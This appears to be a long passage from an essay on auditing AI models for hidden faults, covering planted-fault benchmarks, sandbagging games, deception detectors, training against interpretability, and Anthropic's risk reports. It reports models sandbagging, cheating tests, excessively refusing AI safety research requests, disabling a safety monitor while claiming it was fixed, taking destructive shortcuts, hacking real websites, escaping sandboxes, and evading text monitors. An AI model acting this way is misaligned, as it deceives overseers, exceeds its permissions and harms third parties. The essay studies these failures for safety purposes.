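| Results of an automated behavioural audit | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools all make the model write something other than a normal reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text. In the second method, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, it continues an answer whose opening words the examiner has chosen. These tools didn't help when the agent had to think of the inputs itself, but they became effective when a helper model generated a wide variety of inputs and ran them all.

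None of the five white-box tools did as well overall. On models that had learnt from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. In one case, the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

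A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. Sparse autoencoders found features in this model for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models report misalignment they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

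These results are evidence against relying on white-box tools when a small model uses them. A more capable agent might use the same readings better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. The black-box results would also look worse on harder models. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because those models tend to reproduce the kind of text used to introduce the fault. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

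### Games that include sound models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an examiner would wrongly flag a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured both missed faults and false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The other three were sound but had harmless odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might confuse the examiners.

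After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, the examiners had classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and flagged all three sound models. Random guessing would have classified half the models correctly on average. Across many tests, the probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model where black-box methods had failed, but they also reacted to the harmless habits.

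The examiners then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. In the end, the examiners classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

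Anthropic's own audits did better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the company's pre-release audit. They trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign variants. When one saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it disabled the monitor's checks for misaligned behaviour and reported that the monitor was fixed.

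An automated agent tested the models in thousands of conversations, and a human researcher then classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores singled out only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost it when summarising thousands of them. The audit examined behaviour, not activations, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

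Catching three saboteurs out of three also leaves a wide range of possible miss rates. By the same calculation as for clean trials, the upper 95% bound on the miss rate *p* is the solution of

(1 − p)³ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.63.

To bring the bound down to 1%, examiners would have to test about 300 independent faulty models and catch every one. Even then, the bound would apply only to faults like the ones researchers planted.

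### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A planted fault may be unusually easy to see inside a network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models from which researchers had made them. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

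δ = average of (h_after − h_before).

δ revealed the planted behaviour even though the passages were unrelated to it. One organism had learnt a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers translated its δ into words, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added δ to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply mentioned coffee for cat lovers.

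An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without it did so for 39%, although it could ask ten times as many questions. For more specific details, the success rates were 30% and 1%.

This probably happens because all the training examples for such an organism share one theme, so the model can predict slightly better by representing that theme all the time, even when the text is about something else. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the planted subject, though in some models the mixing also weakened the planted belief. A white-box tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained organism may therefore be detecting a side effect of the planting that a natural fault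 would not have.

Planting a fault can also damage a model in other ways. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a good organism should remain about as capable as the original model, and its reasoning and activations should still look natural. In 80 organisms from an earlier project, the score for natural reasoning was less than half that of the original model. Wang and colleagues retrained these organisms by showing them pairs of answers and favouring one from each, instead of giving them answers to imitate. This made the organisms significantly more natural and more capable.

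They then planted biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients or aggressive treatment for young ones. An AI examiner investigated 163 of these organisms. The researchers also measured how often an organism's written reasoning openly used the bias when its answer was biased. This rate correlated with the success of black-box audits at 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

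Black-box examiners did well mainly on organisms that stated their fault. The figure doesn't prove that one caused the other, and part of it may reflect differences between the three biases. The examiner found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. But the figure suggests that testing on organisms that readily state their faults makes black-box methods look better than they would on a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. White-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the examiner worse at finding the age bias.

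Researchers don't yet agree on how to make organisms more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data. Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons, and their organisms had almost no readable traces to remove. They prefer to average the faulty model's weights with the original ones:

w = (1 − q) · w_original + q · w_faulty.

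In one organism, *q* = 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, and smaller values weakened it.

A planted fault can also be harder to find than a natural one. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag may do so out of habit, with no reasoning for an examiner to read. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might write down its plan or adapt to the examiners' methods. Researchers therefore don't know whether planted faults make a given scanner look better or worse than it is, so they can't correct their results by a fixed amount.

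### No known deceiver to test on

The natural fault that matters most is strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to bring about some result. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody has the examples needed to test a detector for it. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player chooses it for its effect on what the opponent believes. Other deception is not strategic. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learnt that whining opens the door. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

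To tell deception from habit, researchers would have to change what the audience believes and see whether the model changes its behaviour to match. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, for example, is probably acting from habit. A language model that plays a deceitful character may also just be following instructions. And a prompt can change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may not be a lie.

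Tests of reading tools face a similar difficulty. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a program using the tool's descriptions ranked the true account of a conversation above false ones in all 320 comparisons. But the accounts contained only claims that could be checked against the conversation. The test did not cover claims about the model's own processing, which are the ones an examiner of a deceptive model would need to trust.

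Researchers could test a detector on statements that a model believes to be false without establishing why it makes them, but they would still have to know what the model believes. They could also take their labels from a model's chain of thought. Smith and colleagues considered this sound for the models of 2025 but doubted that it would remain a complete solution. It works less well the more a model can reason without writing its reasoning down.

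Real misbehaviour provides more natural examples than planted faults. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, apparently tried to mislead a grader with a false variable. It is still unclear whether such an act is part of a lasting strategy or a habit that training rewarded. The known cases are also the ones that were caught, so a scanner would probably detect a larger share of them than of deception in general.

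A detector trained on simple cases might also work on harder ones, as often happens in machine learning. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility, but researchers would need some hard cases to confirm it. Until then, they can test scanners on organisms made in many different ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend, because nobody knows which kind most resembles future models. A scanner that worked on all of them would deserve more trust than one that worked only on models trained on documents.

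Perhaps the best defence of planted faults is that they can expose bad scanners. If a scanner can't find crude sabotage, a developer has little reason to expect it to find careful sabotage. This inference can fail because strategic deception and trained reflexes may look different inside a network, and a scanner could detect one but not the other. Tests on planted faults can therefore measure a scanner's false-pass rate for those faults, but the rate for natural strategic deceivers remains unmeasured. If a developer ever confirmed that one of its models was such a deceiver, researchers could run existing scanners on it and see which ones passed it.

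## Using scans to choose and correct models

With Amodei's oracle, a company could keep training, repairing and scanning models until one passed. This search for an aligned model could succeed even if nobody understood why the final attempt worked.

### What the oracle would leave undone

The search can find an aligned model only if training sometimes produces one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the company will need 1/*s* attempts on average, which is ten if *s* is 10% and 100 if it is 1%. If *s* is zero, the oracle will reject every candidate, so the company will know not to release them but will have no aligned model.

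Repairs could shorten the search. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 essay by Sam Bowman, describes how this might work with imperfect tools. Developers audit a model at several points during fine-tuning. When they find a warning sign, they look for its cause in the training data and logs, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, and try again with a change that addresses it. An oracle's forecasts would help them decide what to change, which its verdict alone would not. If it forecast that the coding agent would copy customer records whenever a test lacked realistic data, the engineers would know which training examples to look at first.

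Even a partial diagnosis can be useful. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "off" but could not say why. Goodfire thinks better tools for tracing behaviour to its causes might have let OpenAI follow up on this impression in time.

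Someone would also have to choose the standard the oracle applies. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, covers actions that go against Claude's constitution (the company's document on how its models should behave) or are self-evidently undesirable. It leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. An oracle built to this standard would pass a coding agent that accidentally pastes the server password into a public log. An oracle could inform decisions about very powerful models but not settle them. Amodei told Patel that such decisions would need a politically legitimate process involving the models' developers, elected authorities and the people affected.

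One company's oracle also doesn't reduce the risk from models made by companies that don't use it. Bowman acknowledges that his plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time to carry it out. Other companies would also have to believe the results. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals probably won't persuade people to take strong and expensive action. A true oracle could avoid this problem by identifying a situation in which the model would misbehave, which anyone could then set up and observe. A scanner that finds only a suspicious pattern of activations doesn't make such a demonstration possible.

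### When some faulty models pass

Now replace the oracle with a scanner that approves every sound model but also approves a proportion *f* of faulty ones. The probability that a model is sound, given that it has passed, is

P(sound | pass) = s / (s + (1 − s)f).

If 10% of candidates are sound, and the scanner passes every sound model and 5% of faulty ones, the probability that a model that passes is sound is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 0.69. If only 1% of candidates are sound, the probability falls to about 0.17. A sound model then turns up about once in 100 attempts, but a model that passes turns up about once in 17, so a search that stops at the first pass usually stops too soon, with a faulty model.

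A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass even if every candidate is faulty. Among 20 independent faulty candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If 10% of candidate models are sound, a model that passes the scan has a 99% chance of being sound only if the scanner passes no more than about one faulty model in 900. If 1% are sound, that limit falls to about one in 10,000. To establish even the one-in-900 rate at the usual 95% confidence level, examiners would have to catch about 2,700 independent faulty models without missing any, and no audit so far has come near this.

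These calculations assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If the company instead has only one training recipe, which has a 10% chance of always working and otherwise never works, a first candidate that passes is still sound with probability 0.69. But if the company retrains until something passes, it will always end up with a passing model, and that model will be sound in only 10% of cases, the same as without a scan. The company could have avoided this by taking the failures into account, because one rejection by a scanner that approves every sound model shows that the recipe doesn't work. Real training attempts probably fall somewhere between these two cases, so anyone judging a model that has passed should ask how many earlier versions failed.

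Using several scanners helps if they miss different faults. In the first example, adding a second, equally good and independent scanner would raise the probability from 69% to 98%. Bowman's plan relies on half a dozen or more largely independent checks, including interpretability, behavioural tests and monitoring after release. He thinks that if all of them were excellent, developers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without seriously weakening the checks. With only two or three, a dangerous model might get through after a handful of rounds. He presents these figures as judgements and warns that any estimate depends on how common misalignment was to begin with.

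### Keeping the scan out of training

Amodei told Patel that "we should never train for interpretability". A scan result can influence a model in three ways that differ greatly in strength.

The most direct way to correct a model with a scan is to include the scan's reading in training, so that the training software adjusts the model's weights to improve the reading. This can teach the model to evade the scan instead of removing the fault. A false-pass rate measured on other models then no longer applies. If every faulty model has learnt to pass, the probability that a model is sound is still 10% after it passes, the same as before the scan.

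A company can instead use the scan only to accept or reject finished models. It then doesn't use the results to change any weights, so each faulty candidate still has a 5% chance of passing and the arithmetic above holds. But the more faulty candidates the company scans, the more likely it is that at least one will pass.

Revision falls between these two. Researchers see a bad scan, change the training data or method, and train a new model. Information from the scan reaches the next model only through people's decisions. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, whereas training on the reading can adjust billions of weights at every step. Amodei compared revision to overusing a validation set, and thought it the lesser danger because people make the changes by hand.

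AI agents can now do this work too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes, checked the scores on several behavioural benchmarks, and tried again.

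The winning score was typically the best of roughly 150, and the researchers point out that this biases it upwards. For example, if 150 methods all have a true score of 50 and each measurement has a random error of about two points, the highest measured score will typically be about 55.

Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, and did not use its results to select methods. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the chosen methods also did better in nearly all the Petri comparisons. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

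So even heavy automated revision need not ruin an evaluation if the revision uses varied benchmarks and the final test stays separate. But the study used behavioural tests of well-known failures in small models, and did not examine whether a scan of a model's internals would remain reliable under the same kind of revision.

### How Anthropic separated training from testing

The Mythos Preview report describes how Anthropic tries to keep these pressures separate. Anthropic wants to avoid what the report calls "Goodharting", where a model learns to do well on an evaluation without behaving well in comparable situations. The name comes from Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

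Anthropic says it does not train against monitors that read activations or chains of thought, with two exceptions, both involving written reasoning. The first is that some fine-tuning data came from transcripts of earlier models, and the filters that selected it had access to those models' chains of thought. The second is that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

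Nobody knows how much this mattered. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, models have to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. On runs with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The rise could have other causes, including Mythos Preview's greater general ability.

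Anthropic acts on what its monitors and audits find, so they influence training indirectly. It compares its procedure to the split between training, validation and test sets. Audits and monitoring serve as the test set. When they reveal a problem, researchers build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use this as a validation set while they develop a fix. The data used for training comes from a third, separate source.

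For subtler problems, Anthropic also tries to find the cause before it intervenes. Its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, and researchers traced this to an imbalance in other training data that made the models react to certain features of a prompt's style. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so improvement on those requests was better evidence that they had removed the cause. The fix for blackmail by the model took several months. Anthropic has deliberately left some other issues alone, including whistleblowing by the model, because it had not done the analysis it thought a proper fix required.

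During early use inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself extra access or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. It designed the tasks to differ from its evaluations and did not reward the model for completing them. Rewarding completion might have taught the model to take the same shortcuts more covertly.

Anthropic concludes that the risk of Goodharting in Mythos Preview is low. Its procedure is much more careful than training directly on the evaluations, but the company is judging its own work, and the test set is not fully held out, because every problem an audit finds shapes the next round of training. The report also says that errors in the model's development, including the one that exposed its reasoning, reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

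Anthropic's audits have since produced something like a false pass. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It then added evaluations for the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope. This is a sensible response to a known failure, but if a future model passes the new evaluations, that will be little evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

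### The dispute over training on internals

Some researchers think a ban on using interpretability in training would give up too much. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath describes current training as guesswork, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and hope the evaluations catch everything that matters. He wants developers to see what each training example would teach the model and choose which lessons it learns.

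McGrath gives the example of a text that solves mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes a model better at mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to break down the adjustment that such a text would make to the model. The adjustment affected features for mathematics and pirate speech, as well as unrelated ones, such as a feature for encouraging language. In principle, a developer could keep the mathematics and discard the rest. McGrath warns that simply blocking the unwanted part fails because the model learns the same thing in another way. He prefers methods that do not "fight" the training algorithm, and says that some have worked in Goodfire's experiments so far.

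He also reports that Goodfire used a probe to reward a model for avoiding made-up facts. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, not the one being trained. The method reduced fabrication, and the probe could still detect fabrication in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. This is evidence that training with a probe does not always make the probe stop working. However, the evidence comes from a company that sells interpretability, and a model that makes up facts differs from one with a reason to hide its aims.

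Neel Nanda also defends this research, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026). He argues that all training optimises for some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason why developers may base that stand-in on a model's outputs but not its internals. Using internals might also let developers specify aims that are hard to define through behaviour, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons and not only because somebody is watching. Nanda expects such methods to work best when they steer a model between two ways of learning the same task, since the model then has an acceptable alternative. He is more worried about training that regularly updates the probe, because he thinks it would eventually make the model hard to probe. He doubts that frontier developers will adopt any of this soon, because changing their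 training systems would be difficult, though one commenter thought the changes would take a few days.

Critics who replied to Nanda focused on which tests would remain after training. Developers who train against bad behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its internals, to see whether the fault is gone. But if they train against the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have no deeper evidence to check. One critic also expected AI companies to adopt any useful method unless it had already been proved harmful, which he thought put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

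McGrath and Nanda reply that interpretability includes more than one tool. McGrath suggests training with fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing with slower, more flexible ones, such as activation oracles. He concedes that this is hypothetical and that tools which share assumptions about how networks represent concepts may fail together. Nanda adds that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be a dependable test set, so critics may be protecting something that does not exist. He lists several open questions, including whether training against a probe makes other kinds of tool less reliable.

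Much of the disagreement is over how many more sound models such training would produce and how much it would damage the tools kept for testing. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how the two interact.

| Effect of training on internals | Candidates that are sound | Faulty ones that pass the final scan | Chance that a passing model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 10% | 5% | 69% |
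| Better models, scan unharmed | 40% | 5% | 93% |
| Better models, scan damaged | 40% | 50% | 57% |
| No better models, scan damaged | 10% | 50% | 18% |

In the third row, four times as many models are sound after training, yet a model that passes deserves less trust than before. Researchers could estimate both quantities by planting faults in models, training against one tool, and measuring how often the fault remains and how often the other tools still find it. Until they have done so for a range of faults and tools, Amodei's rule is the safer policy for models that a company intends to release, but it is not a good reason to forbid the experiments. Redwood Research notes that researchers who can detect misalignment can study how to remove it by iterating or even training against their detectors, and that this is more useful when the detectors are more robust.

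### What Hubinger thinks is still hard

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes where he expects trial and error to stop working. He considered most language models of the time fairly well aligned, and he thought developers could train away faults that are easy to detect. But he worried that they had not yet encountered the problems he expected to make alignment difficult.

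One difficulty is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. As long as people can read a transcript and tell whether the model did something wrong, they can correct it and check that the correction worked. Once the work becomes too complex to judge, they lose this *ground truth*, the reliable record of right and wrong they need to improve anything. Hubinger thought that models had not reached this point in 2025, although reviewers already needed AI help with some long transcripts.

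The other difficulty is making sure that a model behaves well for reasons that will still hold in situations nobody can check. Developers had already seen models pretend to be aligned, but those models wrote down their reasoning and were easy to catch. Hubinger expects later models to hide it better. In his view, a model can play many characters, and training favours the ones it plays successfully. Training therefore selects against imitating a superintelligence while the model is too weak to do it well. A more capable model could play that character successfully, and a misaligned version of it would be much harder to detect than the crude villains that models have picked up from fiction.

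He is most concerned about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that this would lead to catastrophe, and in 2025 he still considered it the greatest danger, although developers had done little such training. Money, influence and staying in operation help with almost any long-term task, so training could reward a model for seeking them. It could also produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to act aligned during training, so that training did not change those goals. Rewards for good results would then stop correcting its goals, which could change in any direction.

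Hubinger's argument depends on several steps, which he does not claim are inevitable. If he is right, developers may eventually have to "one-shot" alignment. They would be unable to reliably evaluate the trained model, so they would need a training process they trusted in advance. He expects the best evidence for such a process to come from trying it on model organisms.

Hubinger wants interpretability mainly because it might preserve the ability to learn from mistakes. A more capable model can pretend to be aligned more convincingly, but he sees no clear reason why it should be better at not thinking about the pretense. He proposes using interpretability to watch for misalignment during training and to develop remedies for faults that only internal evidence reveals. Revising training in response to what the tools find would create at least some pressure toward models whose faults they miss,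 so developers would still need separate tools that they had kept out of this process.

With an oracle, developers would not have to get alignment right on the first try, because they could detect a faulty model even if it behaved well. They could also check whether a model had good intentions when its work was too complex for people to follow, though not whether an honest model had made a mistake. But an oracle would not make long-task training produce sound models. If only one candidate in 1,000 came out of that training sound, a company with an oracle would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get one. With the scanner that passes 5% of faulty models, a candidate would pass after about 20 attempts on average, but it would have only a 2% chance of being sound.

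## What scans have contributed to release decisions

Developers decide whether to release models using tools far weaker than an oracle. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. Some of these cards now include evidence from the model's activations. This evidence could change the company's release decision, support a decision made on other grounds, or make no difference.

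### Suppressing the sense of being tested

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested and found that its measured behaviour changed. Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail experiment used the same model and the same idea.

In the simplest version, researchers look for a direction *v* that separates the model's activations on test-like prompts from those on realistic ones. While the model works, they replace each activation *h* with

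h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. They then compare how often the model misbehaves with and without the change.

If misbehaviour rises when researchers suppress a model's test awareness, the model may have been behaving well because it suspected a test, or the change may have disturbed it. Subtracting a random direction of the same length helps to tell these apart. Suppose a model helps with harmful requests 2% of the time normally, 5% with its test awareness suppressed, and 4% with the random direction subtracted. Then only about one of the three extra percentage points is likely to come from the loss of awareness. If misbehaviour doesn't rise, the model may be sound, or it may still recognise the test through a representation that the researchers missed.

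Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and has since used the method on later models. Its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview calls the method realism steering. Suppressing test awareness made Mythos Preview modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist with misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic describes this as in line with its earlier models. The ordinary tests had therefore made Mythos Preview look somewhat stricter about misuse than it was, but had not obviously missed deception or power seeking.

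Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that realism steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when a situation seems real. Its researchers also did not use the method in their most realistic audits, where the model worked with real tools on isolated computers and sometimes with copies of the company's own code.

### How much the scans counted for Mythos Preview

White-box tools found things in Mythos Preview that its written output did not reveal. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card's alignment assessment, reports that the tools regularly showed representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same set of summaries, reports that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29%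 of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Its written reasoning mentioned being tested about 30% more often than that of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, so the comments alone would have been a poor guide to what had changed.

These findings carried little weight in the risk update. To judge whether the model would attempt something harmful, Anthropic relied on its alignment audit, internal trial use, monitoring of the training data and tasks, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model could act covertly. Interpretability appears in two supporting places, realism steering and a remark that the company was "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it had done on recent models.

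Anthropic addressed test awareness mainly by watching the model do real work, even though internal evidence should be most useful on this problem. Even if the model mistakes a real task for a test, the evidence is still representative, because the task is a sample of what the company wants to know about. Anthropic acknowledges that ordinary work contains few strange or extreme situations, and it used realism steering to cover some of that gap.

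Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for previous models. It also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but expected the model to pose the greatest alignment risk because people would give a more capable model harder work and less supervision. A scan of the weights could not have settled that part of the assessment, which depended on how people would use the model.

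The timing of the discoveries also limits how much can be credited to the scans. Before using Mythos Preview as an agent internally, Anthropic gave a team from alignment, interpretability and security 24 hours to examine it. According to *Section 4a*, the team ran about 12 assessments in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours. These behaviours, which included destructive shortcuts, emerged in early internal use. White-box tools could then help describe what the model was representing when it behaved this way.

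Anthropic had also tested its audit on a model with a planted fault that resembles Hubinger's 2022 example of a plan hidden in a database. The model introduced bugs into code only after it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed the fault, but the company's monitoring of models in use caught the harmful behaviour, and its training monitor flagged the data that had produced it. Audits had found the misaligned models in earlier exercises, but only one of those exercises used a fault that researchers had worked hard to hide.

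### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" that summer because of a set of security incidents, not a scan. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to its increased uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

The AI commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, in one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past records on a large scale. Part of the failure was that nobody had checked earlier, and even a perfect scanner would have found nothing unless someone had applied it to those runs.

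Interpretability had already partly explained similar behaviour. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Failing to recognise the rules is not the only reason such a model breaks them, so teaching it the rules again would probably not be enough.

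That finding doesn't explain why the model goes ahead anyway, and neither it nor the company's audits led anyone to predict attacks on real organisations. According to a critic's list that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's first public explanation, in a letter to Congress, was that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and the company later walked the letter back. Amodei replied that this episode was among those that "could have been handled better".

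The two explanations would call for different remedies. If a model attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of the exercise, better test environments should help. If it knows the target is real and continues, the fault lies in the model. Readings of its activations could help distinguish the cases, because they might show whether it represented the target as fictional. But in December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team still considered this a question it needed to answer.

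### A definition that needs a better scanner

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which followed the incidents, defines misalignment in terms of a model's internal computation. As thezvi quotes the definition, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. According to the definition, that understanding may require interpretability tools that don't exist yet. A model that schemed within a single pass through the network could count as misaligned even if its output looked harmless.

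The April update had already suggested a matching quantity, the fraction of possible inputs on which a model's computation is misaligned. If m(x) is 1 when the computation on input *x* is misaligned and 0 otherwise, this is

c = average of m(x) over all inputs x.

Without an oracle to measure *c* directly, Anthropic has to infer it from behaviour, and the inference is strong only when *c* is large. If the coding agent's computation is misaligned on one ticket in a million, an audit that tries 10,000 random tickets has about a 1% chance of including such a case. Anthropic therefore trusts its audits more to find faults that appear across many situations, and relies more on trial use and monitoring to find faults that appear in only a few.

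The August report sorts risk into three groups: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that pervades the model's work, and unknown misalignment confined to certain contexts. For each group *k*, it multiplies three quantities, so that

total risk = Σ Pₖ · Hₖ · Uₖ,

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H the harm expected if it does, and U the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. A clean scan would mainly lower P for the two unknown groups. Much of the argument that P is already low depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and Anthropic accepts that several other claims would fail if this one were false.

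The evidence for that claim comes from tests, which a model that recognised them could deliberately fail. thezvi thinks the readings from natural language autoencoders provide some reassurance. They give modest help in defending other evidence against the objection that the model knew it was being tested, which behavioural evidence can't do by itself. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also concedes that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

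METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's method. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Its review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion more than the way Anthropic reached it.

Some of thezvi's own objections also concern the method. If misalignment is pervasive and nobody has detected it, the developers badly misunderstand the model and shouldn't count on their safeguards to contain the harm. The report also relies heavily on eight specific pathways to disaster. As in Amodei's point about training and test sets, showing that each pathway is unlikely would be better evidence about unforeseen disasters if the developers had not designed their safeguards with those same eight in mind.

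METR has also tested the monitoring that the risk argument relies on. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for reviewing its models' work, which uses Claude models to read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. Anthropic reports that the first version of one monitor largely withstood five out of ten moderately sophisticated attack strategies, while a version that could reason before answering scored seven and a half. But both versions caught the best human-made strategy only about 0% of the time. These monitors read text, including the model's written reasoning, so they can miss hidden reasoning, as the tests can.

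### More awareness and fewer escapes

For its newest models, Anthropic summarizes white-box evidence of test awareness as a number that it can compare between releases. According to cheema, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readings show no sign of test awareness, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or unconnected to the model's behavior, and 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts that score at least 6.

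The table below lists these rates alongside results from a separate test reported by Help Net Security, for which Anthropic ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox.

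| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice | Scenarios with use of outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

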